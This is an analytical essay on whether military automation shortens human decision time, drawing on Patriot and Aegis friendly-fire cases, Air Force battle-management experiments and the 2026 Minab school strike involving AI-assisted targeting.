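Some proponents argue that a commander who insists on approving everything will lose control anyway, because the enemy will act before the approval arrives. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, applies this argument to the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. It says AI can reduce the first two steps to almost nothing, but as long as a person has to decide, the cycle can go no faster than that person. An enemy who lets machines decide would go through it many times faster, so human review would be a handicap as well as a safeguard.

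The writer's evidence comes from cyber security. According to the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a day in 2026. If defenders take two days to review a repair that an AI system proposes, attackers may already be inside the network.

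This argument is convincing for some cyber defences but doesn't easily apply to missiles, because an air strike, unlike most bad software repairs, can't be undone. The writer recognises that lethal decisions are harder and doesn't recommend rushing into full autonomy, but asks what the human reviewers actually do. If they repeat all of the machine's work, much of its speed is wasted, and if they don't, they may not be much of a safeguard. That question is worth asking of any particular system, but a reviewer can sometimes catch an obvious mistake, such as a hospital on a list of targets, without repeating the whole analysis.

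Human approval is a serious handicap only if deciding is the slow part of the operation. Cutting an artillery unit's decision from two minutes to two seconds makes practically no difference if the unit must wait two hours for ammunition, but two minutes is far too long when a missile is four seconds away. The enemy also has to be willing to automate, and its machines have to be right often enough for speed to help, since shooting at decoys faster mainly uses up ammunition sooner.

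A commander may have goals besides winning each exchange of fire. One who is trying to keep a border clash from becoming a war might prefer to lose two drones rather than let the remaining drones retaliate immediately. Faster weapons could give that commander more influence over who wins the clash but less over whether it spreads.

### Buying time in a crisis

In a 2019 paper, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green consider how automation might affect the risk of nuclear war. Scharre had written in 2016 that autonomy removes slack, but here he and his colleagues also make the opposite case. Leaders in a crisis receive more data than their staffs can read. If software could turn that data almost immediately into an accurate picture of the enemy's forces, leaders would have less reason to assume the worst. An enemy who knew they had this picture would also have less to gain from a surprise attack.

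Automation can also leave more time for deliberation by shortening the steps before and after it. Leaders' decision time is the time until an attack arrives, minus the time their staff needs to detect and confirm it and the time their forces need to carry out an order. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Minutes until the attack arrives | Minutes to detect and confirm it | Minutes to carry out an order | Minutes left to decide |
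|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side automates | 20 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Only the defender automates | 20 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| The attacker also automates and strikes faster | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The defender gains ten minutes by automating alone, but ends up with less time than it had at the start if the enemy also automates to attack faster. Horowitz and colleagues say in a footnote that automation may be useful when one side adopts it and harmful when both do. They also fear that leaders who expect to lose quickly might strike first, or hand launch authority to officers in the field.

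A Soviet system called Perimeter shows how automation could take pressure off leaders. According to former officers, once someone activated it in a crisis, it would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and then check whether the military leadership was still in contact. If no order to stop arrived within a set period, between 15 minutes and an hour, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. Soviet leaders who received an ambiguous warning could then wait, because their forces could retaliate even if the leaders were dead. Accounts differ on how the system worked, and some former officials say the Soviet Union never deployed it. Giving leaders more time in this way would also have left fewer people to catch an error during the crisis.

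Information from automated systems helps commanders only if it is accurate. The Soviet Union had a computer program called VRYAN that was supposed to warn when the United States was close to decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to feed it reports that fitted their leaders' suspicions, and its results then made the leaders more suspicious. Faster processing would only have alarmed them sooner. No government has data on the run-up to a surprise nuclear attack, so engineers cannot train or test a warning system on real examples.

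Horowitz and colleagues leave open whether automation would make nuclear war more or less likely. They expect governments that trust their ability to retaliate to be cautious about automation, and governments that fear losing that ability to take more risks. The leaders who most need extra time in a crisis may therefore be the most willing to hand decisions to machines.

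## The view that training, design and organisation decide the outcome

In the late 1960s, Pentagon planners considered a common system to defend American troops and ships against air attack, but found a fully common system impractical and let the Army and Navy develop their own. The Army's became Patriot, a land-based missile battery, and the Navy's became Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Each can detect, classify and engage a target by itself. In 2003 the Army let Patriot do so while a crew watched, whereas the Navy normally requires an Aegis crew to approve each shot. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, describes how two very similar systems ended up with different training, doctrine and habits of command.

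People who hold this view think similar automation can leave a crew with a lot of control or almost none, depending on how engineers designed the controls, what instructors taught the crew and what the organisation rewards.

### High reliability theory and Sagan's reply

This view draws heavily on high reliability theory, which Perrow's critics have long cited against him. Highly reliable organisations train their people and pay attention to near misses. According to Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), they also defer to whoever has the most experience and let people on the spot take charge when something goes wrong. Experienced operators may ignore a procedure that would make matters worse. These organisations also stay wary after long periods of success. This is difficult, and several have had to build subcultures that put them at odds with their parent organisations.

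The political scientist Scott Sagan replied in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of close calls in the history of American nuclear weapons, which had looked like a favourable case for the theory because no weapon had ever been set off by accident. He argued that backups can themselves cause failures and that safety competes with an organisation's other goals. People who fear blame also play down incidents that others should learn from.

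Patriot is a reasonable test of Sagan's point about learning, because the Army had warnings long before 2003.

### How Patriot came to fire automatically

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where it is far easier to confuse a friendly aircraft with a target. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use that mode.

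In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for operators to manage each step, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no losses. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thinks this success made the Army complacent. The Army reduced operators' training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the automatic mode, but by his account it had no effect. A member of the team that investigated the 2003 accidents later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

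This account is Hawley's own, and people remember their correct predictions better than their wrong ones. But if he is right about the near misses, the Army drew the wrong lesson from the kind of incident that, according to high reliability theory, a good organisation studies, much as Sagan would have expected.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq and had just begun to descend. A Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles picked up the aircraft, and its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The system sent a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in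 self-defence, and the missile killed both airmen in the Tornado.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists eight groups of contributory factors. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the airmen didn't know because the cockpit did not necessarily show that kind of failure. The battery could query only an encrypted code, since its computer lacked the current codes for a simpler one. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power would presumably not have replied to either kind of query. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through another battery and had poor information about the aircraft overhead.

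The criteria in the Patriot computer were also very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq had. It also counted "autonomous" operation among the factors, but it used the word to mean that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that it fired automatically.

Instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crews had trained against generic threats and had little practice at recognising false alarms. If the crew that shot down the Tornado had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement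 when it fired. That makes it hard to treat the accident as one crew's mistake.

In the British account the crew launched the missile, so the case is also a poor example of a weapon firing by itself. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating protocol in that war as "largely automatic" and said operators were trained to trust the software. A person made the decision to fire, but had little to base it on besides the machine's classification.

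### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any further launch, so they told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody set a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, a Patriot radar produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding explains that Patriot radars could create such false tracks when they worked close together and followed the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that steers itself with its own seeker as it nears the target. With no ballistic missile to find, the PAC-3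 hit a US Navy F/A-18 flying nearby and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The standby rule was an attempt to restore time for decisions, and it did add a step. But the launcher had no setting between being unable to fire and firing immediately, so the order to get ready was in effect an order to fire. Better training might have reminded the director of this, but a better design would have removed the need to remember it.

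According to Central Command's summary, however, as described in a news report in the AI Incident Database, operators believed they had detected a real missile that threatened American forces, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. If so, the officers meant to fire, and a better standby setting would not have saved White. Hawley also says that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, but a Central Command spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both statements can be true, because the board only recommended the reprimand.

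The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No more ballistic missiles came, but Hawley says the order effectively put Patriot out of action, because such missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission.

### Two in 11, or two in 41,000

Patriot batteries fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were against their own side. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same few weeks, which works out to one aircraft lost to Patriot for every 20,500 sorties, though both this rate and the 18% can mislead.

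The first figure depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles and made the same two mistakes, only about 2% of its engagements would have been wrong, even though the crews and software were no better. The figure also makes Patriot look reckless because it counts only the shots and leaves out every time a battery correctly let a friendly aircraft pass.

The second figure makes Patriot look safer than it was for some pilots. Many of those sorties probably never came near a battery, and aircraft with working transponders were in much less danger. Neither figure gives the chance of being shot down for a pilot descending towards a battery with a dead transponder.

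Real targets were rare, which helps reconcile the two figures. The Defense Science Board puts the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. At that ratio, even a system that almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile will fire a noticeable share of its shots at friendly aircraft. An automatic mode built for heavy missile attacks was therefore poorly suited to this war, and the board recommended giving operators more control.

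Other sources count differently. Ding gives three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%. In the third, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 two days after the Tornado was lost, and the F-16's pilot fired at the battery and hit it without hurting anyone. This was a dangerous confusion, but it should not count towards a rate of wrong shots because Patriot had not fired at the F-16. Boese, in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, also reports that Patriot units did not engage six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land.

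### Aegis and the Vincennes

The Navy gives Aegis crews more say over what the system treats as a threat. Before a deployment, crews write "doctrine statements", if-then rules about a contact's speed, altitude, range and transponder signal, which they should update when the ship moves to a new region. The British inquiry wanted roughly this kind of narrower rule for Patriot. The ship also has a key-operated switch that disables the missile launchers.

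| | Patriot in Iraq, 2003 | Aegis in normal Navy use |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Supervised autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| People in charge | A crew of limited experience and junior rank | The ship's commanding officer |
| Rules for recognising a threat | Generic for anti-radiation missiles | Written by the crew for the region |
| Expected threat | A known, limited set of missiles | Aircraft, missiles, ships and submarines |

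As the last row shows, the two services were preparing for different threats, so organisation should not get all the credit. Montgomery, a Navy commander, also has reservations about her own service's approach. Operators of Aegis ships told her they did not trust the system enough to let it fire on its own, partly because they did not fully understand how their rules interacted. She fears that supersonic missiles could sink a ship while the system waits for human approval.

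Human approval did not prevent the worst accident with Aegis. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The airliner was sending a civilian transponder code and climbing steadily. The ship's crew attributed a military code to it, got no answer to their radio warnings and classified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. They also reported that it was descending towards them. The captain ordered two missiles fired, which killed all 290 people on the airliner.

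The Aegis system on Vincennes correctly recorded the airliner's climb and transponder code. The crew of the frigate Sides, 18 nautical miles away with a less advanced radar, identified the same aircraft as civilian, and her captain decided it was no threat. The captain with the better equipment made the worse decision, but the comparison is far from controlled because Sides was not in a gun battle. The captain of Vincennes was directing the fight with the speedboats and had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

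Arkin attributes the mistake partly to scenario fulfilment, but Ding reports that later examinations favoured the explanation that the crew had too much information on displays that were hard to use. The screens did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings and calculate it themselves. The computer may also have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to an American aircraft that was descending to land on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received correct information about the American aircraft's descent.

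A more recent accident suggests that the Navy's approach still depends heavily on preparation. On 21 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It hit one, forcing both airmen to eject, and narrowly missed the other. According to the Navy's investigation, as summarised in Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, the data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, the identification system had been failing for weeks, and watchkeepers on Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship had been away from the carrier it was protecting for nearly 60% of its time at sea. One officer complained that the group's joint exercise at sea had lasted only two days.

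Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but almost five minutes passed before the battle watch captain gave the order to stop. Gettysburg had fired both missiles within about a minute. Even a prompt order might have come too late for the first jet, but a working data link or a reliable count of returning aircraft could have prevented the launch.

### Ding's argument about software development

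Ding thinks that normal accident theory and high reliability theory both begin their analysis too late, when armed forces are already using a weapon and engineers have made most of the choices that matter. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90% of the decisions relevant to safety were made at the concept stage.

The American military has usually developed software by the waterfall method, in which officials fix the requirements and a contractor then designs, builds and tests the system in that order. The people who will use it have little influence until near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding argues that this leads to accidents because displays are awkward to use, nobody discovers how crews will really operate the system, and known faults are left in place to avoid reopening the design.

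The Vincennes display is his best evidence for the first of these problems. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of such systems. In the 1970s he pushed for an indicator of how altitude was changing, and he recalls screaming at his boss about it. As he remembers it, the Navy read a requirements document and came back for one meeting of a few hours. Ding points out that the official report on the accident mentions the captain over 70 times in 153 pages and never mentions RCA. Sagan's worry about blame seems justified here, since designers can't learn anything from an inquiry that looks only at the crew.

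For Patriot, Ding relies on the Defense Science Board's finding that the identification system had performed badly in exercises for years without anyone properly fixing it. Operational testing had also shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor taught operators about it.

Ding gives another Patriot failure from 1991, when a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in Patriot's software grew worse the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they assumed crews would not leave the computer on for so long. Ding says a better Army culture could not have prevented this.

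## Does autonomy leave less time to decide?

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide, and the captain of the Vincennes had less than four. Autonomy accounts for only some of the reasons people can run short of time.

Decision time may be short simply because the threat is fast. A missile flying at almost three times the speed of sound gives a ship's crew very little time, with or without computers. Automation can also shorten the steps around the decision, such as finding a target or working out which aircraft should attack it. That leaves people more time to decide if their deadline stays the same, and less if their superiors use the time saved to set an earlier deadline. Each side may also speed up because the other does. Autonomy may well cause these last two effects, but it doesn't cause the missile's speed.

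These causes are easy to confuse. The Patriot crew would have lost nothing by waiting. They thought they had to hurry only because the computer had misclassified the Tornado as a missile.

### A missile coming over the horizon

Suppose a missile flies 5 metres above the sea towards a ship whose radar is 20 metres up. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 27.6 km away. (Radar engineers estimate this distance in kilometres as 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres.) The ship has to hit the missile before it comes within 5 km, so everything must happen while the missile covers 22.6 km. The ship's system needs 8 seconds to track the missile, and the interceptor needs 7 seconds to fly out to it. The crew can use whatever remains:

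decision time = 22,600 / v − 8 − 7

Here v is the missile's speed in metres per second and the answer is in seconds. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any particular ship.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to cover 22.6 km | 75 | 25 |
| Decision time for one missile | 60 | 10 |
| Decision time per missile, four missiles and one supervisor | 15 | 2.5 |
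| Decision time for one missile if tracking takes 2 seconds instead of 8 | 66 | 16 |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the decision time to a sixth, because the 15 seconds for tracking and flight stay the same. To have time for a second shot if the first misses, the crew has to decide at least 7 seconds earlier, which leaves about 3 seconds against the faster missile.

The figures for the raid assume that all four missiles appear together and that the supervisor judges them one at a time. The supervisor could instead take the full ten seconds to decide on one order for the whole group. A single order would be reasonable if all four tracks were certainly missiles, but it would give the supervisor little chance to notice if one was an aircraft.

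In this example, automation gives the crew more time. Quicker tracking adds six seconds, which hardly matters against the slow missile but increases the decision time by more than half against the fast one. Earlier detection would add far more. If an aircraft's radar detected the fast missile at 100 km and passed the track to the ship, the crew would have about 90 seconds instead of ten.

Letting the ship fire by itself doesn't change any of these numbers, but it does change what happens when the time runs out. If the supervisor is still undecided after ten seconds, a semi-autonomous ship doesn't fire and the missile gets through, while a supervised autonomous ship launches the interceptor. Hesitation therefore risks the ship in the first case and a wrongful engagement in the second.

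### One supervisor and several machines

The raid is a small example of a more general problem, which is how many machines one person can look after. Researchers who study robots call this number fan-out. They calculate it from the neglect time, which is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long a person needs to deal with it when it does need attention:

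fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can search by itself for 60 seconds and then needs its operator for 10. While it searches, the operator can attend to six others, so the fan-out is seven. If the fighting becomes confusing and each drone needs help after only 20 seconds, the fan-out falls to three, and an operator with seven drones has four more than they can handle.

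Even seven is optimistic, because it assumes that the drones need help one at a time and that the operator never rests. In practice, drones will sometimes need help at the same moment and have to queue. If neglect and interaction times vary randomly around these averages (with exponential distributions, the usual textbook assumption), a drone waits an average of about 16 seconds for the operator in a group of seven and about five seconds in a group of four. If all seven need help at once, for example because smoke has drifted across the area, the last one waits a minute.

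The wait matters more for some weapons than for others. A semi-autonomous drone that needs approval does not fire while it waits in the queue, so the worst result is usually a missed opportunity. A supervised autonomous drone may keep attacking during the wait, which then adds to the corrective time. A faulty weapon that fires every ten seconds would fire one or two extra shots during an average wait of 16 seconds, before the operator had looked at it.

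Better autonomy lengthens the neglect time. If the drones could search for five minutes without help, the fan-out would rise from seven drones to 31. A commander could then leave the operator with seven drones and plenty of time to think about each, or assign the operator another 24. Fan-out doesn't predict which option an army will choose, but an army short of operators will be strongly tempted to assign more drones.

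### How much faster planning has become

Since 2025 the US Air Force has been measuring how much decision-support software speeds up its battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and match them to tasks. It tests the software in simulated battles during a series of two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming).

The first experiment, in April 2025, covered an early step in which staff work out what they can and may do about something they have found, such as attack, rescue or resupply it. Battle managers first worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then faced similar scenarios with the new software. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports an initial finding that teams with the software decided seven times as fast on average, with about as many errors.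 The participants had already had some practice when they used the software, which may explain part of the gain in speed, but probably not all of it.

In the second experiment, that summer, the software had to choose weapons for given targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that a human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. That is about 400 times as many plans per minute, but Major General Robert Claude said that some of the software's plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits particular weather. The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more favorable and says the software was about as accurate as people. It also says that two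 companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

Nobody can read 6,000 solutions in an hour, since that would allow 0.6 seconds for each. An officer who spent two minutes on each of the ten plans would need 20 minutes to check them all, and by then the human staff would have finished writing their own three. The officer could save time by checking only one or two, but would then have to trust the software to rank the right ones first.

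*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in the third experiment, in September 2025, people took about 19 minutes to produce a plan and only 48% of their options were valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best program reached 97%. The conditions favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everybody received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people forgot under pressure but the software retained. The company behind the best program had also reformatted the data and translated the narrative parts in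 advance.

Ohlund added that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that proposing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. Cutting that step from 19 minutes to one shortens the whole process by only 18 minutes. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, which some of the software had handled poorly in the summer, so organisers added it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed.

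The Air Force chained three steps together in May 2026 in a larger experiment called MASH. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that one battle manager said a single tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that with the software they could complete five or six in that time. That is roughly ten minutes each, but it is one man's estimate, and the Air Force had not finished analysing its data. The organisers of another DASH event, which ended in September 2026, collected data on workload. Their lead researcher told Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, that a well-designed team of people and machines frees up operators' attention.

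It seems clear that software can make parts of planning much faster, but the experiments measured how long teams took to produce an answer, not how long anyone then had to judge it. Commanders get more time to judge only if nobody uses the time saved for extra strikes. The battle manager in MASH described his gain as five or more additional taskings, not as more time for the first.

### Targeting in the Iran war

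The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 gave some idea of how commanders use such savings. US forces used the Maven Smart System, software by the American company Palantir that combines satellite images and other intelligence and helps staff pick and rank targets. It ran with Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. Commanders can ask the combined system to list targets such as radar stations or missile batteries in order of importance. After an attack, it can review the damage reports and draw up a new list within minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

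Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed into minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, according to people familiar with a Pentagon review. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites their interviews with Bloomberg. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a speaker who claims that AI tools can turn hours or even days of work into seconds. None of these accounts includes measurements for individual targets.

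US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. An essay in War on the Rocks calculates that this left about 86 seconds for each decision. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that one person made every decision, one after another, during that day. If 20 teams had worked in parallel around the clock, each could have spent nearly half an hour on every target it reviewed. Planners could also have picked many of the targets weeks or years before the war. The 86-second figure therefore shows that a single reviewer couldn't have kept up, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how long the actual reviewers took.

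The campaigner Hehir (April 2026) pointed out in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the two allies claimed 4,000 targets in the first four days, more than in the first six months of the campaign against Islamic State. She argues that faster systems give people less chance to notice errors. Her comparison shows that the bombing was unusually intense, but the allies may also have had more aircraft and missiles and a longer list of fixed targets than they had against Islamic State. Measuring the software's contribution would require knowing how many targets the same staff could have prepared without it.

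### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a Pentagon investigation found the strike had killed 123 children, while a UN-backed fact-finding mission counted more than 150 people dead. The Inquirer reported at least 175 dead.

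The building had once been part of a military compound, and US databases still listed it that way. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground that had appeared over the years. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* explains that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the people preparing the strike never received the warning.

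Accounts of AI's part in the mistake have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the mistake was probably a common human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited people who agreed. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation later told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

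These accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest. Some people left the database out of date, and others wrongly assumed that a program would detect the problem. The first group's failure doesn't excuse that assumption, which looks like ordinary automation bias.

Nobody has established that AI decided to attack the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) makes this point and cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who said that people kept the final say over what to attack and when. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. That would make the software's role larger, but a person would still have had to approve the recommendation. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July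 that the Pentagon had released no formal findings more than 120 days after the strike, and EconoTimes described the inquiry as still unpublished in October. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials.

Those officials said the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming air assault had reduced the time available to finalise targets. The administration chose that pace, whereas a ship's crew facing an incoming missile is forced to decide quickly. Surprise may have been a good reason to hit Iranian missile launchers within hours, since their crews could move or fire them. But this target was a building, and planners could probably have struck it on a later day with little disadvantage. Maven may have made the order easier to give by letting staff prepare so many targets quickly, but it is hard to say more without the full inquiry.

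It is also unclear how much a few more minutes would have helped. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. Extra time could have helped only if reviewers had used it to look beyond the database entry. Spending half an hour on the images might have saved the school. Consulting the specialists who assess the risk to civilians might also have saved it, but the Pentagon had cut their numbers and none of them reviewed the site.

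Palantir has since given Maven tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they have already found some inconsistencies. If so, software can save time on checking targets as well as listing them, though unfortunately the checking tools came later.

All of this concerns decision support, not autonomous weapons that pick their own targets. The missile that hit the school in Minab was a Tomahawk, which attacks a place that people have chosen. The strike still shows that people can lose most of their useful time before a weapon is launched, even while they formally approve everything. Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster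 than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Drones that finish the attack alone

Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike. But autonomy can serve purposes other than speed, and Ukraine provides the best example. Many of the small drones there are controlled by radio, and the signal tends to fail near the target, where jammers are strongest and where a low-flying drone drops behind trees or houses. Terminal guidance responds to this problem by keeping a drone on the target its operator has locked on to, even if the link fails.

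Suppose the operator locks on to a vehicle when the drone is 500 metres away. At 25 metres a second, the drone arrives 20 seconds later. The operator may have watched the vehicle for ten minutes before locking on, so autonomy need not shorten the time to decide. But if jamming cuts the link at lock-on, the operator can't call off the attack during those 20 seconds.

Twenty seconds can matter a great deal. In 1999, an American officer needed only nine seconds to steer his weapon away from a church in Serbia. If the weapon had been using terminal guidance and its link had been jammed, he could not have redirected it and might also have lost the picture.

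Jamming can also force the operator to decide earlier. If the link fails a kilometre from the target, the operator must lock on before then, when the target is a small shape on a poor picture. This operator has 36 fewer seconds to examine the target than one who could steer down to the last 100 metres. Jamming causes that loss, and without terminal guidance the attack would probably have failed. But the software also lets the operator attack based on the poorer picture, when an operator without it might have had to give up.

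Both armies also avoid jamming by connecting the drone to its operator with a thin optical fibre that unwinds in flight. Nobody can jam the fibre, so the operator can see the target and steer until impact. Because this keeps a human in control during the last seconds, the fibre's popularity suggests that for many units the main problem is losing the link rather than the operator's slowness. The fibre adds weight and can snag or break, and commanders who want a higher fan-out, meaning more drones per operator, will still prefer software.

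### Speeding up because the other side does

When one side automates, the other side can have less time to decide, even if it has automated nothing itself. Suppose an artillery crew fires from a field, and the enemy needs five minutes to locate the gun and hit the field. The crew needs two minutes to pack up and leave, so it has three minutes to choose a target and fire. If the enemy automates its search and can hit the field within three minutes, the crew has only one minute. The crew will then want software of its own, and if that software works, the enemy's gunners will also have less time to decide.

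This pressure now appears in the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which it revised in April 2026 without announcing the change. The document is unclassified, but the latest public version dates from 2018. Bloomberg saw the new text, in which a chapter on the future foresees AI shortening the time from detecting a target to firing at it and speeding up operations. The chapter also warns that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

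The drafters warn against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and they remind staff in an appendix that automation does not replace human thinking. They also expect software to help by checking whether data from several sensors agree. They call for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but don't supply any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true of current practice, but it leaves open what the department expects to do later.

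The word "may" matters because the doctrine predicts a need without demonstrating one. In a duel between guns, or between a missile and a ship, the side that decides later can lose outright. The opening of the Iran war was different because the attackers chose the day and knew where thousands of buildings were. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Iran was choosing targets so quickly that American planners had to skip their checks. Competition may have influenced the decision to buy Maven years earlier, but it poorly explains the lack of time to check one building in Minab.

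The War on the Rocks essay accepts that Western armed forces have to match their adversaries' capabilities, but argues that they cannot do this with their present methods of review. It proposes a second AI system to challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds before a commander sees it. The time saved would then go to judgement instead of more strikes. The essay concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can take up all the time the machine saved, and a commander who has ten seconds to settle a disagreement between two programs may be no better off than with one. The proposal suits a planned air campaign, where somebody can set a doubtful target aside, much better than it suits a ship under attack.

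A stronger reply to the argument from competition is to automate everything except the judgement. If both artillery crews use software to locate targets and aim, but a person still spends 20 seconds checking what is in the field, most of the gain in speed remains. This stops working once the other steps take only about ten seconds, and someone would then certainly propose removing the person.

### Data that would settle the question

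Armed forces could answer much of this by recording, for each engagement, when a sensor detected the target, when the system displayed it, when a person first looked at it, when that person decided, and when it became too late to stop the weapon. From these times they could work out how long the person had to decide and how much of that time the person used. An operator who approves a strike after five seconds with ten minutes to spare doesn't need a longer deadline, and a rule such as ARI's proposed minimum delay before firing would help little unless he used the time to check.

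The most useful records would come from the same unit before and after it automated, facing threats of the same speed. If decision time fell only when missiles became faster, autonomy would not be the cause. If it fell against unchanged threats because commanders had assigned more targets or more drones to each person, the loss would be the commanders' choice, made possible by automation. To test the effect of competition, researchers would need decision times from both sides throughout a war, to see whether one side sped up after the other did. Armies are unlikely to share such figures during the war.

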